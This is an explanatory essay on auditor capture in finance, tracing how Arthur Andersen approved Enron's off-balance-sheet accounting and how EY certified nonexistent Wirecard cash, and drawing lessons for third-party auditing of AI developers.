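# Auditor capture in finance and what it warns about third-party AI auditors

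## What is an auditor paid to do, and what counts as capture?

An auditor is an outside firm that checks a company's claims and gives an opinion that other people rely on. Auditor capture occurs when the auditor's judgement comes to serve the company it checks instead of those people. The best-known auditors are the accounting firms that examine the yearly accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange. Credit rating agencies do a similar job by grading bonds. Both have failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy trader Enron, EY approved those of the German payments company Wirecard, and the rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. People who design AI policy now study these failures because US states have begun to write outside audits of AI developers into law.

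### Why a company pays to have itself checked

A company's managers know how the business is doing, but most potential investors and lenders do not. The managers also have reasons to make the results look better than they are, since their pay and standing often depend on the figures they report. Investors who cannot tell honest accounts from flattering ones will pay less for every company's shares. This hurts honest companies most, so they have a reason to hire an outsider to check and vouch for their accounts.

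*Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2020) describes this as a way for managers to make their claims credible and so raise money more cheaply. History partly supports this view. Medieval merchant guilds and the early overseas trading companies had forerunners of the audit, and auditing became a profession in Britain and the United States before the law required audits. Some companies still get audits that no law requires, often because a lender wants one.

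An auditor is paid to examine a company's books and report on them. Shareholders, lenders and possible buyers then act on the report, usually without ever having dealt with the auditor. The difficulty, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, is that companies hire, pay and even fire their auditors, who ostensibly represent somebody else.

In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the accounting firm Arthur Young had to give the tax authorities papers recording its view of a client's tax reserves. The client, Amerada Hess, had told the firm not to hand them over, and an appeals court had protected them much as the law protects a lawyer's notes. The justices reasoned that a lawyer is the client's advocate, but an auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing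 public, even though the client pays the auditor's fee.

Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that investors can be relied on to shun companies with pliable auditors. A shareholder with a small stake has little reason to study the auditor, and one who does may not know how to interpret the facts. If an auditor has served the same client for fifteen years, the long relationship may have made the auditor too friendly, but it has also taught the auditor how the business works, and an outsider cannot easily tell which effect is larger. This difficulty is much of the case for regulating auditors rather than leaving the matter to the market.

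US law now makes the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, responsible for appointing the auditor, setting the fee and overseeing the work. Researchers disagree about how well these committees do this. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite studies in which they often fail as monitors, largely because company insiders influence them. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, are more positive. They asked participants to choose between potential auditors in a series of trade-offs, and checked the results in interviews with audit committee members. They conclude that committees seem to get what they want, and that US audit quality seems to have reached a historic high, judging by how rarely companies have to make material corrections to their published accounts. However, these corrections only reflect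 mistakes that someone has found.

### What the opinion promises

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of US-listed companies, sets the rules for those audits. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor is responsible only for its opinion on the accounts, which remain the managers' responsibility.

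The opinion can take four forms. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly. A qualified opinion means that they do so except in a stated respect, and an adverse opinion means that they do not. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually because it lacks evidence. An auditor's power comes mostly from the threat of withholding a clean opinion. If managers hold back records that the auditor needs, the auditor cannot sign one, and investors will notice.

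An auditor who gives a clean opinion does not promise that the shares are a good buy or that the managers are competent, and cannot guarantee that there is no fraud. Auditors test samples and rely on documents, which people who commit fraud work to make convincing. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an older standard, said that assurance can never be absolute because of the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Much of the public believes otherwise, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for auditing AI companies, lists this "expectations gap" among the persistent troubles of financial auditing. Because assurance is limited, a company can collapse in fraud even after its auditor did everything the rules ask. Auditors still have a duty to consider fraud, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stresses in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud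 Detection*, and the PCAOB requires them to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA downwards, for how likely a borrower or a particular bond is to pay what it owes. It is a forecast, whereas an audit mostly looks back at what a company has reported. The rating agency generally takes the issuer's information as given and does not audit it. The usual payment arrangement, called issuer-pays, has the same three-party structure as an audit, in that the seller of the bond pays for the rating and the buyers rely on it. Capture is harder to spot in ratings, though. Cash that a company reports is either in the bank or it isn't, but a single default does not prove a rating wrong, because even a very safe bond has some chance of failing. It takes many bonds, and often several years, to show that an agency's grades were too generous.

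### Gatekeepers and their good names

Legal scholars call auditors and rating agencies gatekeepers. According to Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, Reinier Kraakman coined the term for third parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The managers of a failing company are hard to deter because they may face ruin anyway and a lie could save them. An auditor who goes along with the lie has a fee to gain and a great deal to lose, so a penalty that would not stop the managers may well stop the auditor.

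Part of that penalty is legal, but the larger part may be commercial. In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor John Coffee describes gatekeepers as professionals who "pledge their reputational capital" to vouch for things investors cannot easily verify. An auditor's signature is worth paying for because its earlier signatures proved reliable, and one exposed lie casts doubt on all the others, including those on honest clients' accounts. Arthur Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients before Enron fell. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, Coffee remarked that an auditor would once have had to be irrational to risk its name for a client that brought in less than one percent of its revenue.

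In Coffee's account, audit clients had become worth much more to their auditors because audit firms also sold them non-audit services, such as advice and tax work. Coffee described the audit as having become a "portal of entry" through which a firm met senior managers and sold them more lucrative work. The profession did not accept that this made audits unsafe. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*, Philip Laskawy, who had just retired as global chairman of Ernst & Young, conceded that large consulting fees might look like a conflict of interest. But he called independence a state of mind and thought that partners would generally never approve something improper for a fee, because the firm's reputation mattered too much.

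This is the gatekeeper theory as auditors themselves would state it, and it is partly right. But Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out that if it were a full explanation, we would expect occasional minor lapses and nothing on the scale of Enron or the telecoms company WorldCom. They add that the big firms have since been through many more scandals without the loss of clients that the theory implies. Reputation does restrain auditors, but it is much harder to say how strongly.

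### Capture, incompetence and deception

An auditor may have given a clean opinion on false accounts because it lacked the skill to see that they were false, because the client fooled it despite its competence, or because it had been captured. The distinction matters because better training doesn't help when an auditor already knows the truth and keeps quiet.

A definition by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo helps here. She defined audit quality in 1981 as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

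quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose one auditor discovers 90% of breaches and reports half of those, while another discovers half and reports 90% of those. Both report 45% of all breaches. An investor holding a clean opinion cannot tell which auditor signed it, because outsiders cannot see whether an unreported breach was missed or concealed.

Incompetence and deception both lower the first probability. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* reports that the authorities investigating the Italian dairy company Parmalat uncovered a forged Bank of America document for an account supposedly holding $4.98 billion. The account did not exist. The crudest form of capture lowers the second probability, because the auditor finds the problem and stays silent.

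Capture can also affect whether an auditor finds problems in the first place. An auditor who would rather not find trouble can ask fewer questions and accept weaker answers without deciding to deceive anyone. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Experimental evidence supports the idea. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed what they were saying. An experiment is very different from a ten-year audit relationship, but the result is reason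 enough not to make bad faith part of the definition of capture.

The auditor's own file is usually the best evidence of whether the auditor was deceived, incompetent or captured. If staff recorded a serious doubt and the firm then issued a clean opinion without further work, simple ignorance is ruled out. If the file shows no doubts, the next question is whether an ordinary check would have exposed the fraud. If the forgery would have got past any careful firm, the auditor was deceived. If a letter sent directly to the bank would have exposed the fraud and nobody sent one, deception is at most part of the explanation, and the rest must be incompetence or capture.

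Comparing an auditor's work across clients helps to distinguish weakness from capture. A merely weak auditor should be weak with every client, whereas a captured one should be most lenient where it has most to lose. Checking only whether the errors flatter the client helps less, since companies rarely falsify their accounts to look poorer. The auditor's reaction to a warning may be more telling, because an auditor who has been deceived has strong reason to reopen the work. Different explanations can also apply at different stages of the same case. A forgery may fool an honest auditor in the first year, and by the fifth, after several warnings, the auditor may have become unwilling to look.

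Enforcement records do not sort cases this way. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) coded every allegation in 141 SEC enforcement actions and 153 investor lawsuits against auditors. The most common allegation was failure to gather sufficient evidence, in 200 cases, followed by lack of due care in 177. Lack of independence from the client came up in 122 cases, and bogus audits in only three. The categories overlap because most cases contained several allegations, and one would expect insufficient evidence from both an incompetent auditor and a captured one. Nearly all the cases settled, so these are mostly charges that no court tested.

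Such cases are rare among audits as a whole. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* reports 87 sanctions against auditors in SEC fraud investigations from 1998 to 2010, when about 9,500 entities filed accounts each year. That is roughly one sanction for every 1,400 annual filings. The true number of bad audits must be higher, because the count includes only those that the SEC found and punished.

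Regulators cannot directly observe an auditor's state of mind, so they also regulate the auditor's circumstances. The PCAOB requires independence "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially, so nobody has to prove that the auditor's judgement was actually biased.

### What an AI auditor does

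An AI auditor is an outside body that checks an AI developer's safety claims and practices, using information the public cannot see. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, without necessarily judging the company behind it. An auditor's job is wider, and might include checking how well the company protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased models, and how it makes safety decisions. Customers, insurers, investors and governments would rely on the findings, much as investors rely on a financial audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues compared several fields that use outside checks, including aviation and food safety, and found in financial auditing "perhaps the richest set of analogies". Accountants have shown that outsiders can read a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion without disclosing them, and the failures of such checks are also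 well documented. The distinction between error and deception applies to AI audits too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company says. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

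## Why did Arthur Andersen approve Enron's accounts?

Enron was a Houston energy company that began with gas pipelines, moved into trading gas and electricity, and grew into the seventh largest public company in the United States. In October 2001 it announced large losses from dealings with partnerships that its chief financial officer had run, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had given Enron's accounts clean audit opinions. Investigators later obtained many of Andersen's internal notes and e-mails, so we can check what its partners knew when they approved the accounts.

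### How debts and losses left the books

Enron invested heavily in businesses that would not earn much for years. Borrowing more would have put its credit rating at risk, and it needed a good rating to trade energy. Selling more shares would have lowered its earnings per share. Enron therefore moved assets and debts into special-purpose entities, which are separate legal entities set up for a narrow task.

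This was legal under certain conditions, described in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board. A company could treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk throughout. Otherwise the company had to consolidate the entity, which meant adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million of an outsider's money, and the rest could be debt that Enron guaranteed.

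Enron failed to meet even this low standard with an entity called Chewco. Since 1993, Enron had shared control of an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Sharing control allowed Enron to keep JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its stake for $383 million, and Enron needed a new partner. Enron created Chewco to buy the stake, and Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, chose his subordinate Michael Kopper to manage it.

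Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor. Chewco borrowed $240 million from Barclays with an Enron guarantee and took a $132 million advance from JEDI itself. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, counted as equity. But $11.4 million of that also came from Barclays, as loans documented so that Enron could call them equity. Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, so at most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of the total, was at risk. Andersen reviewed the deal at the time, billed Enron $80,000 for the work and concluded that Chewco passed the test.

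In June 1999 the board allowed Fastow, by then chief financial officer, to run a partnership called LJM1 that would do business with Enron. Its first job was to hedge Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, which meant agreeing, for a price, to bear the loss if the shares fell. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares, which were now worth about $300 million, and could not sell them until the end of the year.

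An entity under LJM1 promised to buy the Rhythms shares at a fixed price if Enron asked, which created a liability of about $104 million. To back the promise, the entity had $3.75 million in cash and some Enron shares, worth $80 million after a discount because it could not sell them for four years. It therefore owed about $20 million more than it owned and had no equity. Andersen still approved the structure. Some calculations in its files valued the Enron shares without the discount, at roughly $130 million, which would have turned the shortfall into a surplus of about $30 million. Powers and colleagues suggest that this may be the error Andersen later admitted.

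The four Raptors, which Enron set up in 2000 with Fastow's second partnership, LJM2, did far more to distort Enron's results. LJM2 put $30 million into Raptor I, and Enron put in its own shares and rights to shares, with a market value of about $537 million. Before Raptor I could start hedging Enron's investments, LJM2 had to receive at least $41 million. Enron supplied that money by paying Raptor I $41 million for an option to sell it Enron shares. On paper LJM2's $30 million was still invested, but LJM2 had already got its money back with a profit. If Enron's investments fell in value, Raptor I would have to pay Enron mostly out of Enron's own shares.

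Enron was, in the inquiry's words, "hedging with itself". Raptor III was even more fragile, because its main asset was stock in the company whose shares it was supposed to hedge. From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of investment losses out of Enron's results. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion for the period, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors, but would have reported $429 million without them.

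Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and advised on them until Enron shut them down, charging about $1.3 million. Andersen was therefore auditing accounting it had helped devise. When the board's finance committee considered Raptor I, Enron's chief accounting officer told members that Andersen had studied the structure and was comfortable with it. Between 1997 and 2001, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals, on top of its regular audit fees.

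### What Andersen's partners knew

David Duncan, who led Andersen's Enron team from 1997, knew the accounting was risky. In February 1999 he briefed the audit committee of Enron's board, using a sheet that rated many of the company's accounting practices as high risk. He wrote on his own copy, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". Investigators for the U.S. Senate (2002) found the note, and a lawyer for his colleague Thomas Bauer confirmed that it reflected what the Andersen partners had told the committee.

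No director objected, and Andersen did not recommend a change. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, later testified that he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits, and that Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them when the directors asked. He also said Enron paid Andersen "pretty hefty fees" to be involved from the start so that the accounting would be right. The directors relied on Andersen's approval, while Andersen could later say it had warned them.

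Andersen's private assessments were harsher. In 1999 and 2000 it put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category, citing "Form over substance transactions" among its reasons. On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. Michael Jones, one of the partners, wrote in an e-mail that they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and whether Enron's accounts disclosed enough about the LJM deals. They also discussed the profits Enron booked from changes in market value, which somebody called "intelligent gambling", and decided to keep Enron as a client.

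A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had checked the disclosures and would give an unqualified opinion. According to Powers and colleagues, Andersen did not tell the committee about the serious reservations its partners had voiced among themselves.

A careful firm should discuss its riskiest clients, and it may keep one if it examines the accounts more closely, so the meeting does not prove misconduct. Jones wrote that the partners thought they had the right people and processes to manage the risk; Carl Bass was one of those people.

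### Carl Bass's objections

Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, a unit that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began complaining about Enron's aggressive accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Andersen took him off the audit of an Enron subsidiary the same year because Enron thought he was "too rule-oriented", as Fox News reported from his later testimony. In 2000 he questioned Enron's plan to book a $50 million gain on a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster.

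The most important dispute was over the Raptors. By late 2000 the Enron investments they were meant to protect had lost so much value that two of the four Raptors could no longer pay what they owed. Enron would have to report a loss unless the two healthier Raptors could cover the other two's shortfall. In December, with Andersen's agreement, Enron arranged a 45-day guarantee among all four and reported no such loss for the year. The problem returned in early 2001. AccessWDUN, covering the 2002 trial, reported testimony that Duncan had argued for pooling the four Raptors, which would help Enron avoid a $300 million loss in the first quarter.

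Bass and his colleague John Stewart concluded that Enron still had to account for each Raptor separately, even with pooling. Duncan's team disregarded their advice, according to Benjamin Neuhausen, another partner in the standards group. Bass testified that the team then approved a different method, which he did not regard as a "substantive fix" either. In late March Enron restructured the Raptors, partly by promising them more of its own shares, and recorded a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million.

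That same month Enron complained about Bass, and the standards group took him off Enron matters. A House committee later released notes by an Andersen executive, and Fox News quoted this line from them: "Client sees need to replace Carl".

Andersen's files also contain two versions of a memo about the December guarantee. In the original, dated 28 December 2000, the Houston audit team wrote that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. The amended version is dated 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses. It adds that the Chicago partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss.

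Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had found the problem, so ignorance cannot explain its conduct. The team that served Enron could overrule the firm's own specialists, and Enron could get a specialist who criticized its accounting replaced.

The Texas board that licenses accountants later took away Bass's and Bauer's licences, finding that both had violated professional standards in their Enron audits. The Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported that many accountants still considered Bass a hero.

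### What Enron was worth to Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, or about $1 million a week in total. Jones also mentioned in the e-mail about the February 2001 meeting that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. Congress was not convinced, and in 2002 it banned auditors from selling many kinds of non-audit services to the companies they audit.

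Even so, as Coffee pointed out, Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's revenue. But it accounted for a many times larger share of the Houston office's revenue. If a firm has fifty offices of equal size, and one office does all the work for a client that brings in 1% of the firm's revenue, that client supplies half of the office's revenue. This example exaggerates Enron's share, because Houston was larger than an average Andersen office.

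Enron mattered most to the partners who had built their careers on it. Duncan had led the Enron team, which provided both auditing and consulting, for about four years. Stephen Goddard, the head of the Houston office, had led it before him. If they had forced Enron to report the losses and it had left for another firm, they would have suffered far more than a typical Andersen partner, whereas partners everywhere would share the damage to the firm's name if the accounts later proved false. This gave the Houston partners a strong motive to be lenient, although it does not prove why they made any particular decision.

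The Houston office's interests only partly explain the approval, because colleagues who could have restrained Duncan also gave way. Fourteen senior partners reviewed Enron as a client and decided to keep it, and Bass's own standards group took him off Enron's work.

### Did Enron hide the truth from Andersen?

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge, mostly from closing the Raptors, and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts back to 1997, because it should have consolidated Chewco, JEDI and the LJM1 entity. The restatement removed $508 million, or about 19%, of the net income Enron had reported for 1997 to 2000. It also added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt in each of those years.

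Andersen's main defence was that Enron had hidden vital information about Chewco. Berardino told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had not known about the $6.6 million in cash that secured the Barclays loans. When the Powers inquiry criticised Andersen, Andrews (2002), the firm's global managing partner, dismissed the inquiry's report in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* as a "self-review" that shifted the blame away from Enron's leadership.

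He had a point about the inquiry. Herbert Winokur, one of its three members, had chaired the board's finance committee while it considered these deals, although he took no part in judging the board's conduct. The inquiry also took its accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor of Andersen. But Andersen let the inquiry see only some of its papers and did not allow interviews with staff who knew the work.

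Some evidence supports Andersen. In the autumn of 2001, Enron produced the documents about the cash, and Andersen then agreed that the accounting was wrong and gave notice of "possible illegal acts". There is also some evidence that Enron tried to keep Andersen from looking closely at Enron's buyout of Chewco in March 2001. The contract described a $5.7 million payment as "breakage costs", apparently because that wording was less likely to draw the auditors' attention.

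But Andersen had good reason to ask more questions in 1997. Berardino acknowledged that the firm knew $11.4 million of Chewco's equity came from a large bank. Andersen's papers show that it also knew about a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, the source of the cash that Barclays held. If Andersen had asked Barclays what security it had, the answer could have exposed the problem. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether Andersen found the cash, or should have found it, when it traced the JEDI payment.

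Even if Andersen's account of Chewco is true, it explains only part of the damage. Chewco accounts for $405 million of the $508 million in restated income and for all of the added debt. The other $103 million came from the LJM1 entity, where Berardino conceded that Andersen's team had made a mistake. The defence also does not explain the Raptors, which Andersen had helped to design. The inquiry found "no question" that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand the Raptors' critical features.

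Most of the cut in shareholders' equity also came from the Raptors. Enron had given them shares and rights to shares in return for promises to pay, and had recorded those promises as $1 billion of new equity. This was wrong because a company cannot count money it is owed for its own shares as equity until it receives the money. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved the larger part, $828 million in March 2001, though Andersen apparently disputed that. In September 2001 Andersen agreed that the entries were wrong and required Enron to reverse them.

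Enron may well have deceived Andersen about Chewco. The LJM1 mistake looks more like incompetence, although it was convenient for Enron. The evidence for capture is strong in the case of the Raptors, because Andersen's specialists had objected before the firm approved the results.

### The shredding and the end of the firm

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, but the trial was about destroying documents, not the quality of its audits. On 10 October 2001 Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, had urged colleagues at a training session to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. Two days later Nancy Temple, a lawyer at head office, e-mailed him a reminder of the policy. By then Andersen's lawyers expected the SEC to investigate Enron. On 23 October Duncan told the Enron team to comply with the policy, and staff shredded large quantities of paper. They stopped after the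 SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November.

Andersen blamed Duncan and fired him in January 2002. Beltran (2002) reported that Odom contradicted the firm's account, testifying that the Houston office began destroying documents after the e-mail from head office. Other witnesses made it harder to prove a deliberate plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred* reported that Bass said he had not taken Odom's talk as an instruction to shred. Neuhausen admitted deleting many of his Enron e-mails after his boss forwarded him the policy, but said he had no idea that regulators might want them.

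Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002. A conviction could bar Andersen from auditing public companies, and clients began leaving before the verdict. The firm gave up its public-company audits by the end of August, a month after Congress created the PCAOB.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Rehnquist (2005), in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, wrote that a company may ordinarily tell its staff to follow a valid document policy, even if one purpose of the policy is to keep information from the government. The law punished only people who knowingly and corruptly persuaded others to withhold or destroy evidence. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and had not required them to link the shredding to a particular official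 proceeding. The Court did not declare Andersen innocent or rule on the Enron audits. Hasnas, in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, pointed out that the decision came too late to save the firm, which no longer existed.

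## How did EY certify cash at Wirecard that did not exist?

EY's auditors at Wirecard had to establish whether a bank held the money that the company said it had. This was a much simpler question than the one Andersen's partners argued over with Enron, which was how to account for deals they mostly understood. Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies, in 2018. By then EY had approved its accounts for about a decade.

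On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that EY could not find evidence for €1.9 billion of the company's cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the losses at €24 billion, spread across about 50,000 shareholders.

### Profits that never reached Wirecard's own accounts

A merchant that accepts cards needs an acquirer, a company that collects each payment through the card network and passes it on to the merchant, less a fee. Acquirers need licences from networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and Wirecard did not have them everywhere. Wirecard said that where it had no licence, it referred merchants to licensed partners, which processed the payments and owed it a commission. The main partners in this third-party acquiring business were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines.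 On paper, they accounted for about half of Wirecard's revenue and most of its profit.

If the partners had paid those commissions to Wirecard, its auditors could have seen the money arrive. Wirecard said that much of it went instead to a trustee, someone who holds money on another's behalf. A customer can reclaim a card payment if the goods never come, which is called a chargeback, and the acquirer bears the loss if the merchant has gone bankrupt. Wirecard claimed that it had guaranteed its partners against such losses and had to leave money with the trustee as security. It still counted this money as its own cash.

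The arrangement made fraud easier to hide. A company that invents €100 million of revenue must also report an asset to match it. If it reports unpaid bills, they pile up each year until someone asks why the customers never pay. Cash in the bank suggests that the customers have paid, and it is harder to check when the account is in someone else's name and on another continent.

The first trustee was Citadelle, a small corporate services firm in Singapore, and the accounts were supposedly at OCBC, one of the country's largest banks. In late 2019 a Manila lawyer took over as trustee, and Wirecard said the money was now at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. Both banks later called the account papers forgeries, and the Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. In 2025 a Singapore court convicted Citadelle's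 head of falsifying letters about the balances in Singapore.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, maintains that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds behind his back. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the presiding judge at his trial, Markus Födisch, said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits.

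### How to check a bank balance

Auditors normally check cash through bank confirmation. The auditor decides which accounts to ask about, finds the bank's address independently, writes to the bank and has the bank reply directly to the auditor. The client authorises the bank to answer but should never handle the request or the reply. International Standard on Auditing 505 requires auditors to keep control of these requests throughout. The auditor should follow up any reply that looks doubtful, and if the bank doesn't reply, the auditor needs other evidence good enough to replace the confirmation.

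The central step in auditing cash is asking the bank directly whether it holds the money. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this with OCBC, the bank in Singapore, from 2016 to 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

A trustee account does make the procedure more awkward, because the bank's customer is the trustee and the bank may refuse to tell another company's auditor anything. But the trustee can waive that secrecy, and one who really held a billion euros for Wirecard would have had little reason to refuse. If the trustee did refuse, the auditor could not have verified a large part of the client's cash, which is a reason to withhold a clean opinion.

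Documents that pass through the client are weak evidence that cash exists, because a good forger can produce them almost as reliably as an honest company can. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the cash is invented. An honest company will produce a convincing bank statement 99% of the time, and a dishonest one with a good forger 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the statement lowers the chance of fraud only from 5% to about 4.8%. If the auditor instead writes to the bank, and the bank would wrongly confirm a non-existent account only 1% of the time, a positive reply lowers the chance of fraud to about 0.05%.

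These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results does not depend much on the details. It also doesn't help to collect more paper by the same route, because a forger who can make one statement can make ten. (AI auditors who rely on a developer's own test results face a version of the same problem.)

Even contacting a bank directly can fail if the client chooses whom the auditor contacts. The cash Wirecard claimed to hold in Manila was backed by certificates apparently from bank employees. After the collapse, BDO said one of its junior officers had falsified a certificate, and the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on another. The fraud was exposed in June 2020, when the banks told EY that the confirmations were false. An auditor could have checked with OCBC directly in any of the previous years.

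### The warnings EY received

In 2008 a German shareholders' association criticised Wirecard's accounts. Wirecard hired EY to review them, and EY became its auditor in 2009. Some of the critics turned out to have bet against Wirecard's shares, so for years afterwards the company could present each new critic as another speculator.

In 2016 an EY employee wrote to the firm alleging that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud in India, where Wirecard had agreed to pay about €340 million for a group of payment companies. Shortly before, a fund in Mauritius had bought the main business for a small fraction of that price. The whistleblower alleged that Wirecard managers had a hidden interest in the fund, that the Indian companies' profits were inflated, and that someone from Wirecard had tried to bribe an EY auditor to approve sales figures.

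EY's anti-fraud specialists opened an investigation, Project Ring, and found signs that supported some of the concerns. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that Jan Marsalek, the Wirecard board member responsible for the Asian business, had the investigation stopped before it was complete. EY kept giving Wirecard clean opinions. The allegations concerned India, so they were not direct evidence about the cash missing from the trustee accounts, but they did concern the honesty of people whose word EY was relying on elsewhere.

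The newspaper's reporter Dan McCrum had begun a series on Wirecard's puzzling accounts in 2015. In January 2019, he and a colleague, Stefania Palma, reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts to create revenue. Wirecard denied it, and in April EY approved the company's 2018 accounts.

The Financial Times article of 15 October 2019 was more damaging because it dealt with the partner business itself. The newspaper published internal Wirecard spreadsheets that listed customers supposedly served through Al Alam. Many of the customers the newspaper tried to contact had closed down or had never heard of Al Alam. In December it questioned whether Wirecard should be counting money held by trustees as cash, so an auditor now had specific customers and balances to check.

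Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers in a German company, responded by hiring KPMG, a competitor of EY, for a special audit. Braun expected it to clear the company. KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 was real. It also lacked adequate proof of about €1 billion in trustee accounts. The partners and the former trustee had not cooperated, and Wirecard had handed over documents late. Wirecard's shares lost about a quarter of their value that day.

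KPMG said that the evidence did not show that the money existed, though it did not say that the money was missing. EY had relied on much the same kind of evidence when it signed three years of accounts. KPMG's task was easier in one respect, because it knew exactly which allegations to test and had six months to do little else.

### BaFin turns on the critics

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, might have supplied the scepticism that EY lacked. For most of the period it did the reverse.

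Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. They profit if a company turns out to be a fraud, so they have good reason to look for fraud and some reason to spread false rumours. Wirecard's shares fell sharply after the Financial Times' reports on Singapore, and BaFin suspected manipulation. On 18 February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, the first time it had done this for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and the journalists McCrum and Palma. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the two journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

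BaFin did have grounds to suspect manipulation. It knew about the episode of 2008, and Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim from Wirecard's side that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, supported the ban at the time. Still, BaFin could have investigated the allegations against Wirecard as energetically as the possible manipulation. It asked for a review of Wirecard's accounts in February 2019, but German law required a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to do the review first. The panel assigned essentially one person to it and had not finished when Wirecard failed.

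BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's banking subsidiary because it classed the parent as a technology company. In November 2020 ESMA published a review criticizing how BaFin and the panel had handled the case. Some BaFin employees had privately traded Wirecard shares, and BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, lost his post in early 2021.

The ban probably made EY's mistake more expensive. Many investors took it to mean that the authorities had investigated the accusations and sided with the company. But BaFin had not verified the cash, and it had little reason to doubt accounts that EY had approved. EY was auditing a company whose accusers were under criminal investigation. BaFin and EY could each take some reassurance from the other, although neither had asked the bank to confirm that the money was there.

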